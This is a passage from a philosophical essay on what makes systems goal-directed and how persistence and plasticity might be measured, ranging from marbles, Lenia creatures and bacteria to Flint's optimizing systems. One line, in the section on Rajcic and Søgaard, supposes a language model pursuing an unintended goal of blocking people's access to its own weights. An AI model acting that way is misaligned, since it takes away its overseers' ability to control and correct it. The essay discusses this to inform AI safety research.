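*The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (2017) argues for an energy condition by counting states. Many initial states end in one goal, as when a football that could have been anywhere in the stadium ends up in the net. This narrows the range of possible states, so their entropy, which measures how many possibilities remain open, falls. The second law of thermodynamics then requires entropy to rise somewhere else. The paper concludes that goal-directed behaviour needs metabolism in a broad sense, even in agents that are not alive.

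This argument does not exclude the marble. A marble that could have been anywhere in the bowl ends up at the bottom, and entropy rises elsewhere because friction turns the marble's energy into heat. The marble then stays at the bottom without any further input of energy, whereas a heated room in winter starts to cool as soon as the heater fails. Heylighen's condition depends on this difference, which does not follow from the narrowing of possibilities.

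The condition excludes the marble, the damped pendulum and the cooling iron, as expected, but it includes some systems that seem to have no goal. Von Bertalanffy's pumped vessel is far from equilibrium, and so is a convection cell, the loop of rising and sinking liquid that forms in a pan over a flame.

CLEA's *The Origins of Goal-Directedness*, from Heylighen's research centre in Brussels, excludes convection cells by requiring resilience. A system has to reach its goal with or without perturbations, and a slightly smaller temperature difference between the bottom and top of the pan may destroy a convection cell. But if someone stirs the liquid for a few seconds and leaves the flame on, the circulation forms again. It stops when the conditions that produce it are lost, but a heated room also cools during a power cut. The two differ in degree, and CLEA does not yet know how large a basin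 of attraction a system needs to be resilient.

*On the naturalisation of teleology* claims that self-organised systems create local order by maximising the flow of energy or material through them. This suggests a better way to separate convection cells from animals. A convection cell carries heat upwards, which reduces the temperature difference that drives it. An animal also uses up its food, but it then looks for more.

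### The creatures of Lenia

Lenia is a computer simulation that Bert Chan described in 2019. Each cell of a grid holds a number between 0 and 1. At every step, the simulation computes a weighted average of the numbers around each cell, and a fixed function converts that average into growth or decay of the cell's number. Some starting patterns settle into compact blobs that glide across the grid while keeping their shape. Researchers call these blobs creatures.

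*Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (Cool, Hartl and colleagues, 2026) tested four kinds of creature by hiding parts of the grid. Cells near a hidden region had to compute their averages from the remaining neighbours. The team released each creature in ten arrangements of hidden regions, facing each of 360 directions, and ran the simulation for 2,000 steps. Three kinds tended to turn away from the hidden regions, although nobody had designed a mechanism for this, and the fourth died when it met one.

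To find out why, the team hid a patch of three cells by three at each point of each creature's body in turn. They counted a creature as recovered once the distribution of its cell values returned to the normal range for its kind. Patches at the centre of the front edge killed the Orbium, the creature that avoided hidden regions best. At some places next to this lethal zone, a patch badly distorted the Orbium, which then regained its shape but faced another way. All four kinds of creature made large turns only during long, distorted recoveries.

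A creature's shape is therefore an attractor, and Cool and colleagues compare the places where patches cause large turns to states near the edge of the attractor's basin. The creature is persistent and equifinal in its shape, but nothing brings it back to its old heading. Cool and colleagues call this partial equifinality, and it explains the avoidance without assuming a goal of avoidance. A disturbance on the right side turns the creature to the left as it recovers, which happens to take it away from the hidden region. They stress that a creature could equally have turned the other way.

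Lenia has no variable for energy, so its creatures do not meet Heylighen's condition of being far from equilibrium, even though they meet many of the classical criteria. Cool and colleagues object that this condition could exclude any system whose use of energy is unusual or hard to see, even if its behaviour is rich. They suggest placing marbles, Lenia creatures and people on one continuum, according to the geometry of their attractors and basins, but leave open whether geometry alone can provide a measure.

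Counting the electricity used by the computer running Lenia would not help Heylighen, because a computer that simulates a marble in a bowl uses electricity too. He would do better to drop the reference to energy and keep the idea behind his condition, which is that the system has to keep producing what persists. A blank Lenia grid stays blank much as a marble stays at the bottom of a bowl, but a creature lasts only because the cells ahead of it fill up as the cells behind it empty. A condition of this kind would admit the creatures and exclude the marble, though like the original it would also admit convection cells and the pumped vessel.

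### Flint's definition

Alex Flint, a researcher on AI alignment, reached a similar account from a different direction. Writers on the risks of AI often describe dangerous systems as optimizers, but have had trouble saying what an optimizer is. In 2020 Flint proposed a definition of optimizing systems instead. On his definition, an optimizing system

1. tends to evolve towards one of a set of configurations, the target configuration set;
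2. does so from any configuration in a larger set, the basin of attraction; and
3. keeps this tendency, with the same target set, despite perturbations.

The system includes both what does the optimizing and what it works on, and the target set must be small compared with the basin. Flint acknowledges that such a system is very close to a dynamical system with an attractor. Unlike Heylighen, he does not require the target to be far from equilibrium, and he counts a ball in a valley as a weak optimizing system.

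Flint's first example is a computer that finds the square root of two. The program starts with a guess, x, and adjusts it to minimise (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² = 2. At each step it calculates the slope of this function, 4x(x² − 2), and moves x downhill by an amount proportional to the slope. The table shows a run in which each move is a twentieth of the slope, and a second run in which someone overwrites the third estimate with 2.

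| Step | Undisturbed | Disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 1.200 | 1.200 |
| 2 | 1.334 | 1.334 |
| 3 | 1.393 | 2.000 |
| 4 | 1.410 | 1.200 |
| 5 | 1.413 | 1.334 |
| 6 | 1.414 | 1.393 |

Both runs approach 1.41421. As Flint notes, this is unusual, since most programs crash or give a wrong answer if someone overwrites a variable they are using. With these steps, every start between 0 and about 2.6 leads to √2, so the program has a basin. The basin is smaller than Flint describes, since he says that the first guess can be any number. A start at −1 leads to the negative root, a start at 0 never moves, and a start at 4 leads to ever larger numbers.

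Flint also gives the examples of a construction crew and a tree. The crew has food, materials and a blueprint, and builds a house inside a sealed chamber. If someone removes a few walls overnight, the crew replaces them the next day. The tree grows towards its full size from a seed or a sapling, and may sprout a new trunk after someone cuts it down. The exact arrangement of its branches depends on its history, but every fully grown arrangement belongs to the target set.

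Billiard balls on a table also come to rest, but if someone moves one of them while they are rolling, they stop in a different arrangement. No small set of arrangements attracts them, so the table is not an optimizing system. A satellite is not one either, because after a nudge it stays in its new orbit. (Flint later gives a satellite as an example of a limit cycle, a loop that attracts nearby states, but an ideal orbit does not attract its neighbours.)

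The AI researcher Daniel Filan had used the bottle cap as a counterexample to earlier definitions. A cap confines water molecules to a much smaller region than they could otherwise occupy, so a definition based only on how far possibilities have narrowed might classify it as an optimizer. Flint answers that the target set and the basin are the same, since both contain just the arrangements with all the water inside. This means that a molecule moved outside the bottle has no tendency to return.

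One of Flint's readers imagined a bottle cap that lets water molecules in but not out. In a sealed room, the molecules outside would bounce around until they hit the cap and went in, so the bottle would gradually collect all the water. This bottle would be an optimizing system, which seems right, because it would do something that an ordinary bottle does not. The second law of thermodynamics forbids such a cap unless something powers it.

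A more general problem is that, taken literally, the definition applies to no closed system. Flint describes his systems as physically closed and their configurations as arrangements of atoms. If a configuration includes the position and velocity of every atom, classical mechanics does not allow a closed system to move from a larger set of configurations into a smaller one, because the volume of a set of states stays constant as the states evolve. A marble can reach the bottom of a bowl from many places, but the motions of the atoms in the bowl will then differ slightly depending on where it started.

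Flint discusses a related worry, that every sealed system eventually runs down. He suggests assuming an external source of power or limiting the claim to a certain period. Neither solves the problem of shrinking sets, because the system must also get rid of heat. The definition works if heat can escape, or if the configuration includes only some of the variables, such as the positions of the walls in a house.

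### Robustness, duality and retargetability

Flint compares optimizing systems in three respects. Robustness is how many dimensions of perturbation a system can absorb, and how large those perturbations can be. Duality is how far the system divides into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. Retargetability is whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target while leaving it just as robust.

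A marble in a bowl is robust to changes in its position and speed, but to little else. A wall on the slope would stop it, and a cube in its place would not roll at all. A builder can cope with missing bricks, a collapsed wall, a week of rain or a broken ladder, but he can also fail in new ways. A small blood clot in his brain can end the work, while no change that small would stop the marble. Flint makes the same point about a robot that pushes a ball down a valley. The robot can lift the ball over a barrier, but changing a single bit of its memory may disable it. Whether the builder is more robust than the marble therefore depends on which perturbations one counts, though he is clearly more robust if changes to his own body are excluded.

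The builder and the house are a clear case of duality. A tree is not, because it can't be divided into a part that does the growing and a part that grows. The marble is harder to classify. Flint says that highly dualistic systems may be robust to changes in the thing they work on but brittle to changes in the part that does the work. A marble returns after someone moves it, but stops in a different place if someone dents the bowl. By this test the bowl would be the part that optimizes, although it only keeps its shape. Brittleness is therefore a poor guide to duality. A dualistic system also need not be brittle, since a robot with spare parts could survive a good deal of damage.

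Flint does not think the division is always possible. Filan had asked whether a person's liver optimizes their income, since nobody without a liver can earn money. Flint replied that the person and the economy together form an optimizing system, but that asking which part does the optimizing is like asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting.

The marble and the builder differ most in retargetability. Tilting a round bowl with a ten-centimetre radius by one degree shifts the marble's resting place in the bowl by less than two millimetres. Changing one digit on a blueprint can move a house ten metres, and the builder is then just as good at replacing missing walls at the new site as he was at the old one. A thermostat is more narrowly retargetable, because its dial can select another temperature but cannot make it regulate humidity.

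### Whether the perturbation clause is redundant

One reviewer of Flint's essay objected that the third part of the definition adds nothing to the second. If a system tends towards its target from anywhere in the basin, it must go on doing so after any push that leaves it in the basin. The argument is valid for any system whose next state depends only on its present state, so that

s(t + 1) = f(s(t))

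where s(t) is the state at time t and f is a fixed rule. Suppose someone changes the state from s to s′. The rule does not refer to earlier states, so from then on the system behaves as if it had started at s′. If s′ is in the basin, the system evolves towards the target. Persistence after a single push inside the basin is therefore a consequence of equifinality.

The disturbed run in the table shows this. One step after the overwrite, the estimate is 1.2, the same as after the first step of the undisturbed run, and the program then repeats the same sequence. An experimenter who had already tried every starting estimate would learn nothing new by overwriting an estimate halfway through.

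The argument requires s to be the complete state. Suppose a robot carries a box to a corner of a room and then switches itself off. The box ends up in the corner wherever it starts, but if someone then moves it back to the middle of the room, it stays there because the robot is off. An observer who described the state only by the box's position would find equifinality without persistence. Including whether the robot is on removes this discrepancy, because states with the box in the middle and the robot off were never in the basin.

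The pushes must also stop for the system to reach its target. If someone resets the estimate to 2 after every step, the program keeps moving it to 1.2 and never gets closer to √2 than that, although each push leaves it inside the basin. Equifinality therefore does not guarantee that a system can cope with continual disturbances, such as those a homing torpedo faces in rough water.

The largest gap in the argument concerns changes to the rule f. *The Complexity-Stability Debate, Chemical Organization Theory, and the Identification of Non-Classical Structures* (2019) distinguishes perturbations of a reaction network's state, which may push the state out of its basin, from structural perturbations, which change the set of organisations the network can form. Busseniers and colleagues also count changes to a system's dynamical rules as perturbations.

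The square-root program can undergo changes of this second kind. It still finds √2 if each move is a twenty-fifth of the slope instead of a twentieth, but if each move is a fifth of the slope, the estimate jumps around without settling there. Replacing the 2 in the formula with a 3 makes the program find √3. Trying different starting estimates under the old rule would not have revealed any of this.

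Changing the rule can also distinguish systems that respond to pushes in the same way. For example, a change in the inflow distinguishes von Bertalanffy's vessel from one with a good controller.

The reviewer could answer by expanding the state to include the size of the moves and the number in the formula. Changing either is then just another push, and the original argument applies. Flint has in effect done this already, since he counts the memory that holds the program as part of the configuration, so the objection is largely right about his own version. But expanding the state also means claiming that the basin contains states with different move sizes, and evidence about different estimates does not support that claim. Some perturbations also add a part that the list of states may have left out, such as a barrier across the valley. The perturbation clause is useful because it requires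 anyone who applies the definition to say which of these changes the system can survive.

### Yudkowsky's measure

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had proposed in 2008 to measure optimization by its result. His method ranks the possible outcomes by an agent's preferences and asks how probable it is that an outcome at least as good would arise without the agent. If this probability is p, the optimization power in bits is

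log₂(1/p)

Eight books can stand on a shelf in 40,320 orders. If their owner wants them in alphabetical order and arranges them that way, she has hit a target with a probability of 1 in 40,320, or about 15.3 bits. If she only cares that the dictionary comes first, the probability is 1 in 8, and the same arrangement counts as 3 bits.

Both Yudkowsky and Flint look for small targets, but Flint also asks what happens after a disturbance. On Yudkowsky's measure, the alphabetical shelf scores 15.3 bits whether or not the owner would put a misplaced book back. The two approaches also differ on programs that solve a problem in one pass, such as one that finds the minimum of a function by algebra instead of a series of guesses. Yudkowsky's measure can give such a program a high score because it hits a very small target. Flint's definition excludes it because it does not converge on that target from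 a range of states, and overwriting an intermediate result would probably ruin its answer. People ordinarily call what it does optimization, so Flint's definition covers only one kind.

Yudkowsky's measure needs a baseline, and the score depends heavily on which one is chosen. Seen from above, the area within a millimetre of the centre of a bowl ten centimetres wide is 1/2,500 of the whole. If the baseline is a marble in a random position, a marble that ends up in that area scores about 11.3 bits. If the baseline is what a marble does when nobody interferes, p is close to 1 and the score is close to zero. The second score is more natural for a marble, but applying the same baseline to a builder requires deciding to leave him out when asking what would have happened anyway. Yudkowsky can do this because he starts with an agent and a world, whereas Flint wanted a definition that did not assume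 that division.

### Trivial targets and uninteresting attractors

*Defining optimization*, an overview for researchers who study the foundations of agency, states that no formal definition has gained general acceptance. It lists as a difficult case the claim that whatever a system did was what it was optimizing for. For example, when billiard balls stop in some arrangement, one could call that exact arrangement their target. The overview does not regard this as a serious challenge, and Flint's definition gives a reason. Very few other starting conditions would have led to the same arrangement, so the supposed target has no broad basin.

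Ergodic systems are a more serious problem. Over a long enough time, such a system visits all of its state space, so it cannot stay in a small target set permanently. The physical laws that govern trees and builders are often ergodic, yet trees grow and builders finish houses. *Defining optimization* concludes that optimization can be a temporary property of a trajectory. This fits well with Flint's suggestion of a time limit, since a tree can grow towards its full size for decades even if its atoms will eventually disperse.

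The remaining difficulty is that many attractors are uninteresting. The temperature of a metal bar evens out from almost any initial pattern of hot and cold, so in terms of temperature the bar has a broad basin and a small target. *Defining optimization* accepts that attractors represent optimizers and holds that the more interesting ones are agents. This is consistent, but a definition of optimization then can't explain what makes a builder different from a metal bar.

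The reviewer who questioned the perturbation clause proposed that the difference is learning. An agent can steer towards an outcome in many worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. For example, a builder at an unfamiliar site can dig a test pit, find clay where he expected rock, and choose deeper foundations.

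## Where the system ends and who chooses the goal

A builder can finish a house despite rain, clay and a broken ladder, but only a system that includes the builder is persistent in this way. Without him, bricks moved by a storm stay where they land. Flint avoids choosing where to draw the boundary by treating the builder and the house as one undivided system. Anyone who divides them has to say where the goal-directed system ends and which result of the builder's work is the goal, since he reliably produces noise and sawdust as well as walls.

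### Field theory

Gunnar Babcock and Daniel McShea, a biologist at Duke University, explain persistence and plasticity by what surrounds a system. In their field theory, a goal-directed entity moves inside a larger structure that guides it, which they call a field. *An externalist teleology* (Babcock and McShea 2021) gives the example of a homing torpedo in the sound that spreads from a ship. As long as the torpedo stays within the sound, it can steer by it from different starting points, which is all they mean by "plasticity", and after a current drags it off course, which makes it persistent. A chemical gradient guides a bacterium towards food in the same way. A billiard ball that hits another does not guide it like this, because it affects the second ball only while they touch.

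Almost any physical structure can be a field if it surrounds something smaller and affects it consistently. Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, even count the mosquitoes of the Alaskan Arctic as one. At their summer peak they weigh about 44,000 tonnes in total and can take 300 millilitres of blood a day from one caribou, so the herds move towards areas with fewer mosquitoes.

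The best evidence for the theory comes from dung beetles. A beetle rolls its ball of dung away from the pile in a straight line, before other beetles can steal it. Some beetles use the Milky Way to keep to their line at night, and they lost their way when researchers fitted them with small shields that hid the sky. McShea and Babcock (2024) make a similar point about watches in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*. An old mechanical watch that runs slow stays slow until someone resets it, but a watch that receives a signal from a phone corrects itself.

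These cases support the claim that a system needs outside information to correct its course, but not the 2023 paper's stronger claim that only the field directs. A Mark 24 would steer away from the same sound if a mechanic swapped the wires from its left and right microphones. Two beetles can roll in opposite directions under the same sky, so each must retain something about the direction in which it set out. The air in a room determines what a thermostat's sensor detects, but the 20°C setting comes from the dial, which is much smaller than the room. Babcock and McShea agree that internal mechanisms are necessary and that a field does not direct most things inside it. But the mechanism also determines what the system steers towards, so it does more than carry out the field's guidance.

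### The ship and its captain

Suppose a captain is taking a ship to Lisbon. If the goal-directed entity is the captain, his field is the ship. Its stairs and corridors stay in place, so he can find the bridge from any cabin, much as a rat finds food in a maze. If the entity is the whole ship with the captain on board, the field is something larger, such as the Earth's magnetism or the satellite signals he steers by. The captain is a small part that directs the whole ship, which seems to contradict the theory that a field guides something smaller than itself. Field theorists answer that each choice of entity has its own field, and the field is larger than the entity in both cases.

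The table adds a third choice, the ship without its captain.

| Entity | Field | Disturbance | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captain on his way to the bridge | The ship | A wave throws him against a rail | He continues to the bridge |
| Ship with the captain | The Earth's magnetism or satellite signals | A storm drives the ship north | The ship returns to its course |
| Ship without the captain | None that affects the rudder | The same storm | The ship drifts |

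The ship and its captain together form a persistent system, although the ship alone does not. These claims are compatible because they describe different systems. Similarly, a software pipeline may recover from a failure only if the system includes the person who restarts it.

McShea and Babcock therefore ask theorists to state the level they are discussing whenever they call guidance "internal" or "external". In a fruit fly embryo, the chemical gradients that guide the cells are external to each cell but internal to the embryo. McShea and Babcock compare this to Simpson's paradox in statistics, where a trend at one level reverses at another. For example, in a university with only two departments, the share of women may fall from 50 to 48 per cent in one and from 10 to 8 per cent in the other, yet rise from 30 to 38 per cent overall because the first department has tripled in size. Stating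 the level of each figure removes the apparent contradiction.

The philosopher Hans Jonas drew a different lesson from a similar case, a pilot steering a ship, which Nahas (2025) describes in *Organisms as Agents*. Jonas thought it obvious that the purpose belongs to the pilot, that the ship is passive, and that the two do not form one purposive whole. He argued that if an automatic device replaced the pilot, cyberneticists would have to attribute the purpose to the whole arrangement of sensor, rudder and connections. He added that a pilot under orders carries out someone else's purpose, so the explanation must go back to the commander, and so on until it reaches a being with concerns of its own. For Jonas, these concerns begin with an organism's need to keep itself alive, which is close to Bedau's condition that goals depend on interests.

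Jonas is right that persistence does not show where a purpose came from. If the ship's owner radios the captain to go to Porto instead, the ship will return to its new course after a storm just as reliably, so we could not tell from this whether the captain or the owner had chosen the port. But we can predict where the ship will go without knowing whose purpose it serves, as we can with the faulty torpedo that steers towards whales.

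### Agency as internal control

Field theorists do not regard every goal-directed entity as an agent. In *Agency as Internal Control* (2024), Babcock and McShea compare two swimmers who move away from a beach. A rip current carries one out to sea although she swims against it. Her movement is goal-directed on their theory, because the current guides it, but it is not something she does as an agent. The other swims out to escape the noise of some children. Her wish for quiet is internal, even though the noise is not. Babcock and McShea suggest that this wish is a large pattern of brain activity that directs the smaller centres controlling her muscles.

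On this account, an entity is an agent to the extent that both the guiding fields and the parts they guide are inside it. Agency usually increases with the number of these fields and how deeply they are nested. A falling rock has almost none, a bacterium has some, and a beetle has more. Even a hurricane has a little, because its rotation shapes the eye at its centre.

Babcock and McShea say that one thing controls another if changes in the first are reliably registered in changes in the second. They take this definition from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who attributed it to the psychologist B. F. Skinner. Under this definition, someone who throws dice does not control the result, even if the movement of the hand determines it. The definition also explains why Babcock and McShea do not think determinism threatens agency.

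An odd consequence is that Babcock and McShea say a bacterium has more agency outside a food gradient than in one, because nothing external is guiding it. The bacterium swims on average towards the food when it is in the gradient, but outside it wanders without direction and eventually starves. They also say that a beetle has more agency when an experimenter has covered its eyes. They welcome this result, and argue that organisms do best when they give up some agency to their surroundings.

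They could avoid it, however, with a better test of what counts as outside control. Their definition does not separate the two swimmers, because louder children might reliably send the second swimmer further out, just as a stronger current would carry the first. Replacing each swimmer with a log would separate them, because the current would carry the log out to sea but the noise would not move it. By this test, the food gradient does not reduce the bacterium's agency, because it would not move a dead bacterium towards the food. The living bacterium climbs the gradient using its own sensors and flagella (the threads that drive it through the water), so it is exercising agency there too.

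### Are organisms being treated as artefacts?

Miguel García-Valdecasas, a philosopher at the University of Navarra, objects to the theory as a whole in *Living systems are targeted* (2025). He argues that it models all goal-directed systems on artefacts and describes too many physical processes as teleological. He distinguishes terminal processes from targeted ones. Terminal processes end in increased entropy, as when a hot iron cools to room temperature. Targeted processes use terminal ones to stay away from equilibrium, as when an animal burns food to stay warm. He adds that living systems produce their own sources of guidance and are directed towards themselves as well as towards outside fields.

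Babcock and McShea accept the word "artefact" for organisms. Aristotle held that natural things contain their own source of change, whereas a bed or a coat gets its form from a craftsman. Babcock and McShea argue that organisms are like artefacts in that something outside them guides them, but they do not require the guide to have intentions. The sun, for example, has no intentions but guides young sunflowers, which turn with it during the day and stop this movement in a greenhouse with a fixed light.

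Babcock and McShea also answered the point about self-produced guidance before García-Valdecasas's paper was published. The cells of an embryo release the substances that form its chemical gradients, so an organism can produce the fields that guide its parts. In their 2024 chapter, they use such cases to answer critics who had taken "external" to mean "outside the organism", including Terrence Deacon and García-Valdecasas in 2023. In response to the objection that their account includes too much, they agree that a ball in a bowl and a rock falling down a well are goal-directed, but only minimally.

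The reply about gradients is convincing, but the dispute about breadth depends on what the theory is for. García-Valdecasas's distinction identifies a difference between what animals and marbles do. But like a marble, a torpedo does nothing to maintain itself as it runs down its battery, so a strict reading would class its run as terminal, even though it corrects its course towards a moving ship. The distinction is therefore better for separating living systems from lifeless ones than for identifying which systems return to their course.

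Nahas objects more generally that artefact models get the order of explanation backwards. An artefact has a purpose because an agent makes or uses it, so a theory of agents cannot start from artefacts. Babcock and McShea similarly think that a hammer has no function apart from someone's intention to use it. But their theory explains a torpedo's behaviour by the sound in the water, not by its maker's intentions. The sound would guide the torpedo equally well if the designers had wanted something else.

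### Nagel's concession

Choosing a boundary still leaves open what the system is directed towards. A log that floats down a river has to end up somewhere, and if it lodges against a bridge, someone could say afterwards that it was heading for the bridge. As with Flint's billiard balls, trying other starting points may show that only a narrow range of them leads to the supposed target. But several targets may fit all the evidence, or people may disagree about whether the process has a target at all.

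Nagel conceded in 1961 that judgements about whether a system is goal-directed may not always have an objective basis. *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited* quotes the passage. Nagel noted that scientists have sometimes classified a system as teleological, then reclassified it when they learned more about its physics. Before Newton, for example, people thought that stones fall and smoke rises because each is seeking its natural place. Nagel considered it at least an open question whether goal-directed systems always differ from others in how they are organised. Observers might often classify the same system differently, depending on their perspective and the assumptions behind their analysis.

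Of his two examples, only the smoke shows that a classification can change while the behaviour stays the same. A stone that lands on a ledge stays there, so anyone who thought it would find another way down was mistaken about its behaviour. But if someone holds a board above a chimney, the smoke flows round the edge and keeps rising, as it did before anyone understood buoyancy. Physicists stopped describing smoke as goal-directed because they had a better explanation of its rise.

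The independence condition in Nagel's later account refers to known laws of nature, so whether a system counts as goal-directed depends on the science of the day. Suppes reports that Nagel did not find this unacceptable, and Suppes himself regards it as an honest admission of a common situation in science.

Suppes also gives examples from engineering. Since the middle of the twentieth century, control theory and operational research have developed elaborate mathematics for reaching stated goals, such as finding the cheapest schedule or the best setting of a machine. He expected robots to be everywhere in the twenty-first century, made mostly of non-biological materials but working on clearly teleological principles. These examples limit what we can conclude from the history of smoke, because engineers can know every part of a robot and still describe it by the task it performs. Better knowledge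 of a mechanism therefore does not always make talk of goals unnecessary.

### The case against objective measurement

Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard, of the University of Copenhagen, go further than Nagel in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. AI safety researchers want to detect goals that nobody gave a system, such as a language model's goal of blocking people's access to its own weights. Rajcic and Søgaard's argument against objective measurement runs roughly as follows:

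1. To measure goal-directedness from behaviour, a researcher has to specify a goal and choose a formal model of the agent.
2. Behaviour does not settle exactly what the goal is.
3. The models that make the calculation feasible leave out important facts, especially that agents respond to one another.
4. Looking inside the system does not solve the problem, because very different internal states can serve the same goal, and a goal depends partly on the surroundings.
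5. A measurement therefore reports how well a model fits a system, and does not reveal a property that the system has by itself.

Rajcic and Søgaard mainly criticize a definition by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, on which a system is directed towards a goal to the extent that we can predict its decisions well by assuming that it is optimizing for that goal. They test the definition on a mouse in a maze. If the maze contains no cheese, every path is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse that is looking for cheese behaves no differently from one that wanders at random. MacDermott's measure gives both a score of zero. Rajcic and Søgaard object that zero is also the highest possible score in that maze, so by this measure all behaviour there is equally directed towards cheese. They regard this as a technical problem that can probably be solved.

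The difficulty about the goal's content is more serious. If the mouse runs to the cheese, its goal might be that particular piece, any cheese, any food, or relief from hunger. Further experiments can distinguish these four hypotheses. The table shows whether each one predicts that the mouse will run to whatever is at the end of the maze.

| Supposed goal | Another piece of cheese replaces the first | Bread replaces the cheese | The original cheese is there, but the mouse has just eaten its fill |
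|---|---|---|---|
| That piece of cheese | No | No | Yes |
| Any cheese | Yes | No | Yes |
| Any food | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Relief from hunger | Yes | Yes | No |

However, no finite set of experiments would rule out every other possible goal. A mouse that passes every test for the goal of eating any food might still have the goal of eating any food except olives. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that this problem has no general solution, but it also arises outside the study of goals. Chemists cannot test every piece of copper, yet they have good reason to believe that copper conducts electricity. The problem shows that claims about goals go beyond the evidence, but it doesn't show that they depend on the observer.

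Rajcic and Søgaard put two mice in the maze, each watching the other, to show what the models leave out. MacDermott and colleagues use a formalism that assumes a single agent whose surroundings do not respond to it strategically. With two mice, each decision may depend on the other, and an observer may need to work out whether a mouse that turns away from the cheese is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell. Game theory can handle such cases, but the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This makes a score hard to compute, but it is not evidence that the mice lack goals, and Rajcic and Søgaard themselves note that absence of measurement is not evidence of absence. An experimenter can also block a corridor and see whether either mouse finds another way, without solving the game.

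As evidence about internal states, Rajcic and Søgaard include a small experiment in which they trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks. They then trained other classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned, and these did no better than chance. This suggests that a goal may be hard to read from a system's parts, but it does not count against behavioural tests, because someone who gave each network fresh examples of both tasks could see which it sorted better. Their point about the surroundings also concerns what is inside the system. A mouse may be searching for cheese while detecting only something yellow, so its brain may contain nothing that corresponds to "cheese".

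The conclusion also relies on a view of goals that they take from Dennett. On this view, an attribution is valid if it predicts behaviour well in its context, so several attributions can be equally valid. The choice of model is then partly a matter of convenience, but the result of a test using a given model does not depend on who runs it. Similarly, the measured length of a coast depends on the length of the ruler, because a shorter ruler follows more of the bays. No ruler gives the one true length, but two surveyors who use the same ruler in the same way should get the same answer.

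### Fixing the description before the test

The same reply applies to persistence. Suppose someone specifies the ship with its captain as the system, Lisbon as the target, winds of up to 40 knots as the perturbations, and two weeks as the time allowed. Whether the ship would reach Lisbon under those conditions is then a matter of fact, however many other descriptions were available. This is compatible with Rajcic and Søgaard's view. They do not think measures of goal-directedness are fundamentally misguided, but they want researchers to state their assumptions. They also recommend simulations where one can observe features such as persistence without attributing mental states.

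Fixing the target beforehand also prevents people from reading it into the result. If the proposed target is the bridge, anyone can test that by releasing more logs from different parts of the bank. "Wherever the log ends up" can't be tested this way because it doesn't specify a place in advance.

This reply does not pick out one correct description. The ship heading for Lisbon is also heading for Portugal, and both descriptions may pass the same tests until a strike closes Lisbon harbour and the captain has to decide whether to go to Porto. The reply also allows a biased choice of perturbations. Someone who considered only summer winds could truthfully report that the ship always arrives, but a merchant with cargo to deliver in January would need to know about winter storms.

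## Measuring persistence and plasticity

Lee and McShea proposed one measure of persistence and one of plasticity, both of which use the system's whole path as well as its arrival. The path matters because two ships may both reach Lisbon on nine voyages out of ten, even if one sails almost straight there and the other wanders around the Atlantic. Both measures require a known goal and a record of how the system moved.

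### Counting moves towards the goal

The measure of persistence is

P = (G/N − R)/(1 − R)

where N is the number of moves, G is the number that bring the system closer to the goal, and R is the share that would do so by chance. On an open line, a randomly moving object approaches the goal half the time, so R is 0.5. If 14 of a bacterium's 20 moves bring it closer to its food, then P = (0.7 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4. A system that always moves towards the goal scores 1, and one that moves at random scores about 0.

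Walls and edges change R. At the edge of a grid, a piece may have three available moves, only one of which brings it closer to the goal, so R is a third. In a corner, every available move may bring it closer. R is then 1 and the formula gives no result, because a system with no goal would make the same moves. Lee and McShea therefore calculate P separately for each region in which conditions are similar. In their example, a blindfolded person looking for a pizza in a field can smell it only from within ten metres. An average over the whole field would combine moves made while following the smell with moves made while wandering.

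The formula has no term for perturbations because Lee and McShea argue that what matters is how a system behaves from its new position, not what pushed it there. They therefore measure its tendency to approach the goal from any point. Flint's reviewer reasoned the same way, and the argument has the same gap here, because the box-carrying robot that switches itself off would score 1 without being persistent.

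### Comparing path length with starting distance

The measure of plasticity is

Q = 1/S

where S is the slope of a line fitted to path length against starting distance. A system that always goes straight to its goal has a slope of 1 and a Q of 1. If starts 10, 20 and 30 centimetres away lead to paths of 25, 50 and 75 centimetres, the slope is 2.5 and Q is 0.4.

Nagel asked only whether a system can reach its goal from different starting positions. Lee and McShea point out that on an unbounded line or grid, even a random walker reaches the goal eventually, so they ask how direct the path is. Q therefore measures efficiency rather than range. A torpedo that can home from 100 metres and one that can do so from 1,000 metres both score 1 if they travel in straight lines, although Braithwaite would have called the second more plastic. Being able to use different routes or means doesn't raise Q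 either. If a rat finds a way round a blocked corridor, the detour counts only as a longer path.

In the simplest case, P and Q are equal. Suppose a walker takes equal steps along a line, 70 per cent of them towards the goal and the rest away from it. It gains an average of 0.4 steps per step, so it needs 25 steps on average to cover a distance of 10, and both measures are 0.4. They can differ if the steps vary in length. Lee and McShea imagine a man who works towards his goal in fine zigzags, so that nearly every move brings him closer, but only slightly. His P is high and his Q is low. A woman who mostly shuffles about at random, but now and then takes long strides straight towards the goal, has a low P and a high Q.

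### Bacteria in a chemical gradient

The first demonstration used recordings of *E. coli* in a narrow channel, where the concentration of a chemical attractant rose steadily from one end to the other. *E. coli* swims in straight runs, separated by tumbles that point it in a random new direction, and its runs are longer when it is swimming up the gradient. Lee and McShea noted each bacterium's position along the channel every half second and counted a move up the gradient as a good one.

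In one band of the channel, 14,329 of 27,560 moves (52 per cent) were good, which gives a P of 0.04. The other bands gave values between 0.03 and 0.05, except for the two at the ends, where the recordings probably missed some of the bacteria's movements. A bias this slight is enough to move a population of bacteria up the gradient over time.

The channel had no set destination, so to measure plasticity Lee and McShea chose an arbitrary finishing line and used the bacteria that crossed it. When the line was 300 units from the end with the highest concentration, the slope was 1.401 and Q was 0.714. At 100 units, the slope was 1.994 and Q was 0.502.

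These values of Q are surprisingly high. If a bacterium's moves are roughly equal in length and P is 0.04, it should swim about 25 units for every unit of progress, which would make Q about 0.04 too. The likely explanation is that the calculation left out bacteria that did not reach the line during the recording. Lee and McShea acknowledge this but see no reason to expect a systematic bias in the slope. But the omission does bias it. The further away a bacterium starts, the more likely a roundabout path is to outlast the recording, so the missing paths are mostly long ones from distant starts. Including them would make the slope steeper and Q lower.

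### A person and a hidden heat source

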